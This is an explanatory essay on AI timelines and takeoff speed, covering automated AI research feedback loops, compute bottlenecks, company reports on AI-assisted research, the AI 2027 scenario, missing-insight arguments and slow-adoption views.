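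The result is very different if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Computing power has become cheaper, but these experiments have grown so much that their cost has risen faster than wages. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

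Both estimates are inconclusive. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data but leaves out the growth in experiment size, which is the main reason to worry about a bottleneck.

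Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. The summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that past improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so each could become progressively faster. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed ability, which takes less compute to train every year, but not if they must always test at the scale of the newest model. In that case, a more efficient algorithm increases what a company can do in its experiments and its main training run equally, so the number of frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

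The computing power needed for training runs could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements have worked better at larger scale. If that remains true, automated researchers might invent algorithms that their company lacks the chips to exploit. But developers may have found these algorithms because they expected to keep buying chips and looked for methods that suited larger scale. If so, researchers short of computing power could look for algorithms that work well with less of it.

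### What the companies report

Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show that automation had gone furthest in coding by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

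Claude has also become good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result depends on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

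Judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%. The choice of moments favours the models, because the researcher had gone wrong in all of them. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results are evidence of improvement over time, but they don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

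OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

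None of these measures gives the speed of research as a whole. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that research overall had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

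Both answers could be accurate. If AI makes people four times faster at two thirds of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only twice as fast. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck when Claude began to produce more code. Still, the poll is poor evidence for the size of the gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's report overlooked a possible large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. A company that watches only for full automation could miss the beginning of a fast takeoff.

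### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to use this evidence to test whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for this, though it appears to be strengthening.

The calculation uses Epoch AI's capabilities index. Raising effective compute by a factor of about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more efficiency. If λ/β is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if each point also raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is real, it amounts to only about 9% per point.

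This conclusion is sensitive to the returns to research. Using the estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year raises λ/β to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure behind that 9% is very likely an overestimate. If research effort had only doubled over the same 16 points, the gain would be a little over 4% a point, too low for either threshold. It is therefore more likely than not that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over this period, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

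An average over 16 points is also weak evidence about the newest systems. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the next steps may help even more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company probably wouldn't make that change unless it found the models useful, but the figure doesn't measure how much additional research resulted.

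If the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may not remain so. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two necessary processes each use half of a company's computing power, cutting one's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other process too.

People could also slow the loop down. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Forecasters took fast acceleration seriously but didn't expect it. When METR asked them in August 2025 whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029,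 the median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

The best-known account of a short timeline with a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. *AI 2027* expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

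| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with humans adding little | 10 |
| August 2027 | Automated research under way | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |

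In the version where the race continues, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. The public doesn't get a cheaper version of Agent-3 until July, and companies have barely begun to use it when the White House realises that an intelligence explosion is under way. Successors replace the most capable systems before those systems can become ordinary products.

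*AI 2027* allows for a computing bottleneck. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as normal. In June, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as normal, but total AI progress is only about five times as fast, because roughly half of progress normally comes from extra computing power, which hasn't sped up.

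Most of the later acceleration has to come from better research decisions. Between March and September, the number of copies rises from 200,000 to 300,000, and their speed rises from 30 to 50 times human speed. That is 2.5 times as much thinking, but the multiplier rises more than twelvefold. OpenBrain achieves this by training Agent-3 in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. If frontier experiments and labour are close to perfect complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, even excellent taste would help only by getting more out of each experiment.

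The scenario also assumes that OpenBrain reaches superintelligence before its software runs out of room to improve. Multiplying the speed of research shortens the time to that limit but doesn't remove it. If research at the ordinary pace would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, research a hundred times faster would reach the same point in 18 to 37 days.

The dates in *AI 2027* were never as firm as its title suggests. It treated 2027 as the most likely single year, but its median forecasts were later, and a July 2025 update delayed the median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. It also allowed that progress during the scenario's 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At five times slower, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become almost four years. *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 post in the Interconnects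 newsletter, argued that the scenario would not come true and described several factors that would slow an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic's report that research was faster in August 2026, but not twice as fast, is roughly compatible with the scenario, where the research speed multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 2 with Agent-1 by January 2027. The report doesn't confirm the scenario's later speedups. A coding assistant could raise research speed by half even if the loop soon stalls, and the jump from 4 to 50 depends on the kind of judgement for which Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence is weakest.

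## Why long timelines might end in a sudden takeoff

Automated AI research can only cause a fast takeoff if today's methods lead to AI that can do the research. Some researchers think an essential idea is still missing. If so, AI might fall short of AGI for decades, until one discovery carries it past human level within months or even days. The argument has four premises:

1. Present methods lack something essential, which more computing power and data won't supply.
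2. Finding it takes an insight, and nobody can foresee when someone will have it.
3. Until someone has the whole of it, AI systems fall well short of AGI.
4. Developers can then build AGI with little further work, on hardware that is already abundant.

The timeline could be long because it depends on an unpredictable insight. Takeoff would be sudden because partial versions of the idea achieve little and the complete version needs no new chips. People can accept either claim without the other. Someone who expects the insight next year has a short timeline and a sudden takeoff. Someone who thinks half the idea would already be useful should expect a gradual takeoff, even if it starts late.

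In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long it might take to invent something as important as the transformer, the design behind today's large language models (LLMs). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about another t. Under this rule, the chance of waiting more than w further years is t/(t + w). Nine years had passed since researchers introduced the transformer. If AGI needs another invention of that size, the rule gives a 25% chance of getting it within three years, a 50% chance within nine, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. The rule is crude because it considers only one past interval, but it illustrates how a missing insight could produce a long timeline without guaranteeing one.

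### Hardware that accumulates while software lags

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast by several prominent researchers. They expected cheap hardware to exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and software to match human ability within another two decades, so that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

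*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of their talk, explains why they doubted that better hardware would by itself lead to the software. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Insights and experiments often have to come one after another, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

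The later the software arrives, the more hardware will be available to run it. Suppose that in 2030 a leading project can afford just enough computing power to run one human-level AI, and that this amount doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project starts with one copy and has two in 2032. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the project can run 1,024 copies immediately. Salamon (2011) points out that the surplus computing power could also run an AI much faster than a human thinks. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, that starts late but smoothly.

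The evidence from 2010 is less convincing now because developers have since made large gains by training with more computing power. To the extent that hardware is the bottleneck, Sandberg's reasoning implies a more gradual start to takeoff.

Developers would also use the surplus hardware before AGI arrives. Davidson calculates that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best systems available. He expects developers to use the chips to get more out of weaker AI, for instance by generating many answers and keeping the best one. He thinks this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years. Some of the hardware's benefit would then come before AGI, making the final jump smaller. The surplus is fully available for a sudden takeoff only if weaker systems can't make good use of it.

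### A simple idea that nobody has found

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability" taking weeks or hours. Christiano's view that worse versions come first assumes that the AI industry quickly finds and uses good ideas. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky was much less confident that it does.

Davidson thinks Yudkowsky's view comes partly from how he interprets the evolution of humans from ape ancestors. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses, or connections between nerve cells, as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans developed science and industry. A modest change to AI might have a similarly large effect. Christiano again replies that developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution wasn't aiming for usefulness. The comparison is a reason to expect a sudden takeoff whenever AGI arrives, but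 it doesn't suggest that AGI will arrive late.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to arrive later because he believes LLMs will never manage projects on their own such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. He expects superintelligence to come instead from a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and none of the dozens of theories about what they do has led to a simulation of practical use. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists and that researchers haven't found it after decades of work. This is good evidence that better algorithms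 are possible, but much weaker evidence for his belief that LLMs can't reach AGI by another route, which he states without defending.

He expects very little to stand between the first impressive results and superintelligence. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. The remaining research might take a team of 15 up to two years, or 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. He doesn't rule out a single training run going all the way to superintelligence.

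This is because the two kinds of AI would learn differently. LLMs become useful quickly by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks imitation is naturally limited to what people already know. Brain-like AI would have to work its way up to understanding, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would be getting it to a useful level, and Byrnes expects the same algorithm to continue past human level with little change. A new approach also won't attract much money or attention until it does something LLMs can't.

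Byrnes challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name the bottleneck that would cause it. The bottleneck would have to let the new AI do impressive things while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He also doesn't think a sudden takeoff depends on AI improving itself, a process Yudkowsky has emphasised. Byrnes expects that by the time AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too.

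Lateness therefore matters less in Byrnes's argument than in Shulman and Sandberg's. If one graphics card is enough, hardware is already abundant, and takeoff would be about as sudden in 2030 as in 2050. The missing idea would cause both the long wait and the sudden takeoff, but the wait itself wouldn't make takeoff more sudden.

### Continual learning and other doubts about language models

The missing piece might be narrower than a whole new kind of AI. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A new employee becomes valuable over months by absorbing context and correcting mistakes, but an LLM doesn't improve with use in this way. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar job.

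He expects AI to become abruptly more valuable once this problem is solved. If copies of one model worked in many jobs and pooled what they learned, the model could master many professions without further advances in algorithms. He agrees that something essential is missing, but he expects companies to release early, faulty versions of it, which would give people plenty of warning.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is another prominent critic of LLMs. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he doesn't consider them a viable path to human intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Neither opinion implies a sudden takeoff, because even if LLMs are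 a dead end, their successor could take a decade to mature, with many useful versions along the way.

Alexander expects the trend to continue. LLMs still improve when companies make them bigger, so companies have little reason to gamble on an alternative. If LLMs stopped improving, he thinks companies would try the alternatives they already knew about, and after a few months of confusion progress would return to its old rate. But he also observes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that a new method could skip that stage because the data centres now exist. Progress might then be much faster than the old trend for a while.

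### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searched 38 historical trends for sudden jumps. The researchers extrapolated each trend and measured how many years early a new record came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five, so the jump would be 95 years. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

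| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 10 years or more, and robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events produced all 14 of the largest robust jumps. The group also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share that did, 12 of 38 (32%), is a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The best chess programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made deep learning famous, didn't produce such a jump in image recognition either.

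The missing-insight argument is about a particular kind of jump, and most of the ten events described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were of other kinds. The SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer liked the idea, and its holds were never filled. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners, but aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, and only their short range had kept them out of the record of crossing speeds.

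Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace observes that by the time people understood such weapons were possible, they were already worth developing on a huge scale. She notes that one other jump, in the temperature at which materials can superconduct, also came with a major revision of basic science.

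Yet even nuclear weapons needed more than an insight. The first bomb came more than six years after the discovery of fission, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that the technical progress included learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity, so the physics alone doesn't explain the suddenness. Another objected that people can make any jump disappear by choosing a convenient measure and time window. A new AI algorithm that ran on existing chips wouldn't need years of factory building, but whether its arrival counted as a jump would depend on what people measured.

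Davidson tentatively gives a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity in AI progress around human level, though this wasn't the focus of his research. He uses AI Impacts' threshold, which counts only jumps worth more than ten years of progress at previous rates. Rapid progress beforehand makes that threshold hard to reach. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year, a jump across his entire 10,000-fold capability gap would be worth less than six years of progress and wouldn't count. The 6% therefore leaves out some jumps sudden enough to take the world by surprise.

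### Whether a new idea would work well at once

New technologies usually work badly at first. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that researchers would have a weak version of any new paradigm before a strong one, and that they might combine the weak version with LLMs. Brain-like AI could also learn by imitation where that helped, even though the brain relies on imitation less than LLMs do. Both possibilities would make AI useful earlier and takeoff smoother.

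The commenter pointed out that LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years to develop. In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes answers that the long series of improvements to LLMs has mattered less than people think. To the extent that the improvements did matter, he attributes this to LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

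Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero also supports his critics in some ways. The commenter estimated that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation. A company with a large data centre might make that jump in one step if the skilled version had needed only a few chips, but not if it had already needed the whole data centre. Programs before AlphaZero also took years to advance through the range of human skill in both chess and Go.

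So much depends on how inefficient the first version is. Suppose it needs a thousand times as much computing power as the brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines. By his estimate, training it would then take about as much computation as training the largest LLMs did in 2022, which leading companies can now easily afford. They could build it well before anyone could train AGI on a graphics card. If efficiency then tripled every year, removing the thousandfold handicap would take a little over six years. Automated research could shorten that, but people would still have a period in which to study expensive, imperfect AI.

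This reply is strongest against the claim that superintelligence will emerge in obscurity, on a few chips. It's weaker against a sudden takeoff inside a large company, because the hardware that makes an inefficient first version possible also allows rapid improvement. The same applies to Shulman and Sandberg's surplus. If the first human-level software in 2050 needed 1,024 times as much computing power as in the example, the project would again start with a single copy, but every gain in efficiency would allow more copies without any new chips.

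### Whether current AI could find the missing idea

LLMs might discover the paradigm that replaces them, which would shorten the timeline. The new paradigm would then arrive in a world where AI had already transformed research. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI's contribution, to bring the next big idea sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

Byrnes disagrees. He thinks LLMs will help find the new paradigm only in the way that research tools such as search engines and programming software do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have so far been much better at running well-defined experiments than at deciding which direction to pursue, and finding an insight that researchers have missed for decades probably depends heavily on that kind of judgement. But experiments that take little time and money may allow researchers to find by trial and error what they couldn't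 work out in advance.

Byrnes adds that it wouldn't matter much to him if LLMs did make the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens after it. This is a reasonable defense of a sudden takeoff, since if the new algorithm goes from irrelevant to superhuman in months, it will do so whether a person or an LLM thought of it. But the argument then no longer supports a long timeline, because the discovery might come within a few years. AI that could make such a discovery would also itself be a useful intermediate system, and it would have given governments and companies a strong warning.

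### What people would see beforehand

On Byrnes's account, the years before superintelligence would look fairly ordinary. LLMs would be better, cheaper and far more common, and people would take them for granted. Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to have doubled in four years by then, but it wouldn't have. The algorithm that would lead to superintelligence might have a few enthusiasts, some good benchmark results and perhaps a profitable use in robotics. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, a specialised technique that most people in AI ignore. The developers might reach superintelligence while still testing the system, before using it even in their own company.

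If AGI depends on a missing insight, a lack of obvious signs that it is near would be weak evidence that it is far away. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next two years. With a gradual takeoff, there might be a 90% chance of obvious signs by now if AGI is that close, and a 10% chance otherwise. Seeing none should lower the estimate to about 1%. But if AGI needs that insight, obvious signs are about as unlikely when the insight is two years away as when it is thirty years away, so the estimate should stay near 10%.

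The commercial success of LLMs also isn't strong evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects them to be useful without leading to AGI. It is stronger evidence against the older view that AI will remain unimpressive until a small team makes a breakthrough. Byrnes's view is hard to test because it is compatible with so many observations. Its most testable claim is that LLMs will never carry out large projects without human help, and he expects to learn fairly soon whether that is right.

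Visible stagnation would be an equally poor reason to relax. Sandberg suggested that if AI made little progress apart from an occasional significant advance, people should suspect that software was the bottleneck and prepare for a late breakthrough, when plenty of hardware would already be available. He doubted that they would prepare, because institutions have little incentive to maintain expensive protections for decades against something that seems unlikely.

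## Why long timelines might come with gradual takeoff

AGI might also take decades because every improvement is hard to make, even if no single idea is missing. Developers would then be slow both to build the first useful systems and to get from those systems to AGI. The difficulty of each step would cause both the long timeline and the gradual takeoff.

In the example from the fixed-difficulty argument, researchers make 5 units of progress a year until the halfway mark, when useful systems raise the rate to 7.5. The second row of this table shows the same example with twice as much work required to reach AGI.

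| Progress needed for AGI | AGI without useful earlier systems | AGI with them | Length of takeoff with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | Year 20 | Year 16.7 | 6.7 years |
| 200 units | Year 40 | Year 33.3 | 13.3 years |

Within each row, a gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner, as in the fixed-difficulty argument. But AGI comes later in the second row, after a longer takeoff. Forecasters who don't know which row applies should therefore associate a late AGI with a gradual takeoff. Halving the speed of research has the same effect as doubling the work.

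The example assumes that the capability gap grows in proportion to the difficulty of AGI. Davidson points out that an easy AGI leaves room for only a small gap, but a hard AGI doesn't have to come with a large one. Most of the difficulty could come before the first useful systems, as in Byrnes's account of brain-like AI, and takeoff could then still be short.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson argues that a large gap is most plausible if AGI is very hard to develop, and he estimates about a 40% chance that takeoff lasts more than five years. He struggled to get his model to produce a takeoff longer than ten years, which happened only if training AGI with 2020 algorithms would have taken at least 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, a hundred times his median estimate.

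### Slower growth in computing power

AI has improved quickly partly because developers have used a growing share of the world's chips to train it, and that share can't grow indefinitely. Davidson thinks this source of growth is more likely to run out before takeoff if timelines are long. Hardware may also be near its physical limits by then. In that case, developers would have to cross the capability gap with resources that grow more slowly than they do today.

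Larger investments also take longer to turn into computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company investing less than $30 million in computing power can rent chips almost immediately. If it invests around $3 billion, it has to wait one to two years for a new data centre. At around $300 billion, existing chip factories can't meet the demand, and a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build.

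Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay progress on METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, E is the computing power used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. As in the equation for the research feedback loop, λ measures how much extra research input helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

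If training and experiments each keep a constant share of computing power, then C, E and A slow down together. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's computing power grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer that their growth rates are proportional. If computing power grew half as fast, the time horizon would then take twice as long to double.

They apply this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply slower growth in computing power from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers make more of the progress toward them after the slowdown begins. At 50% reliability, week-long tasks come about two years late and month-long tasks about four years late, so the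 gap between them grows by about two years.

The delays could be much longer if additional computing power has diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues tested for this in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well, although progress flattened slightly among the largest models. Allowing for this flattening raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. They don't consider data from two families decisive.

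Their forecast also depends on the contestable assumption that computing power limits algorithmic research and labour doesn't. This assumption rules out a software feedback loop. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%. But a vast supply of AI researchers could change the result much more.

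There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic, whose AI progress accelerated in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The finding rests on unpublished data from one company and on its own measure of capability. If it is right, AI progress can accelerate without a matching increase in computing power, and the delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculate are too long.

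### Tasks that resist automation

AI may be able to do some tasks decades before others. Davidson estimates that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks by doing those where data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. The remaining tasks might need much longer training or a different approach. If AI took decades to get from the easier tasks to the remaining ones, people might regard the whole process as ordinary progress.

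*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) makes a similar argument about remote work, meaning all work that people can do from home. Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expected full automation of this work to take about 20 years and gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. He relies partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do best at tasks that evolution didn't optimise the human brain for. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by Erdil's estimate only a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online.

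If this advantage keeps shrinking, AI will at first need about as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. Erdil assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second for one brain, or about 10²⁵ for all of humanity. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10²¹, which is 2,500 times less. He calculates that with spending of $10 trillion a year, the world's data centres could reach ten times the human total in 20 years.

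The calculation gives a rough date, which is only as reliable as the estimate for the brain and the assumption that AI uses computing power no more efficiently than the brain does. Even people who share Erdil's doubts about rapid change dispute the paradox. Narayanan calls it "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Slow adoption

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, however quickly its capabilities improve. They compare AI to electricity and, though they call it "normal," expect it to transform the economy. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

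They divide progress into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explains why the last stage is slowest. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and gained little. The benefits came after about 40 years, once factories had rearranged their floors around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. He thinks this last stage hasn't really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

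Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis.

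Slow adoption would by itself make AI's impact gradual, but AI's capabilities could still grow quickly. Davidson expects the capabilities takeoff to last about three years, yet thinks organisations would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. This assumes that AI does what its developers intend. Superhuman AI might also remove some barriers to adoption, for example by honestly persuading regulators to approve it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly.

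Slow adoption could also limit capability if developers need experience from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving cars, which took so long partly because developers needed field trials to collect data for the next version. If many other skills are like driving, slow adoption will both delay AGI and lengthen takeoff. AI research is the most likely exception, because an AI company can try a new system on its own work without waiting for customers or regulators.

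### What the late forecasts imply about takeoff

Erdil's forecast shows how slowing growth can both delay full automation of remote work and make the last stage before it more gradual. He estimates that AI could automate all remote work when annual revenue reaches about $20 trillion, roughly what people earn from such work worldwide. Extrapolating Nvidia's growth from early 2025 put that point seven to eight years away. He expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000, and thought it plausible that the growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue.

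Suppose revenue has seven doublings to go and the first takes a year. At a constant growth rate, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, they take 26 years, and the last one takes eight and a half. If revenue follows capability, AI that can do half of remote work by value would then exist for years before AI that can do all of it.

Erdil still considers explosive economic growth plausible, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and people can reinvest the proceeds in chips, factories and research. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median estimate for when US growth will exceed 5% a year. He therefore thinks a slow approach to AGI could end in rapid growth.

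Expert surveys also give late dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' figures would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050.

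The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. The date also doesn't indicate how gradual takeoff will be. AGI in 2050 could follow 20 years of increasingly useful systems or a breakthrough in 2049.

### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 has overtaken

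The predicted slowdown in revenue had not appeared by 2026. Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years. Todd's figures show the combined revenue of frontier companies growing much faster than that in 2025 and early 2026. Two years of growth can't refute an eight-year forecast, but they should raise the 30% chance Erdil gave to automation within a decade.

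Forecasters with shorter timelines also underestimated some capabilities. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits predictions made on January 14 for the year and finds that the software engineering ones looked much too conservative within weeks. Yet progress in 2025 was slower than the fastest forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures averaged roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

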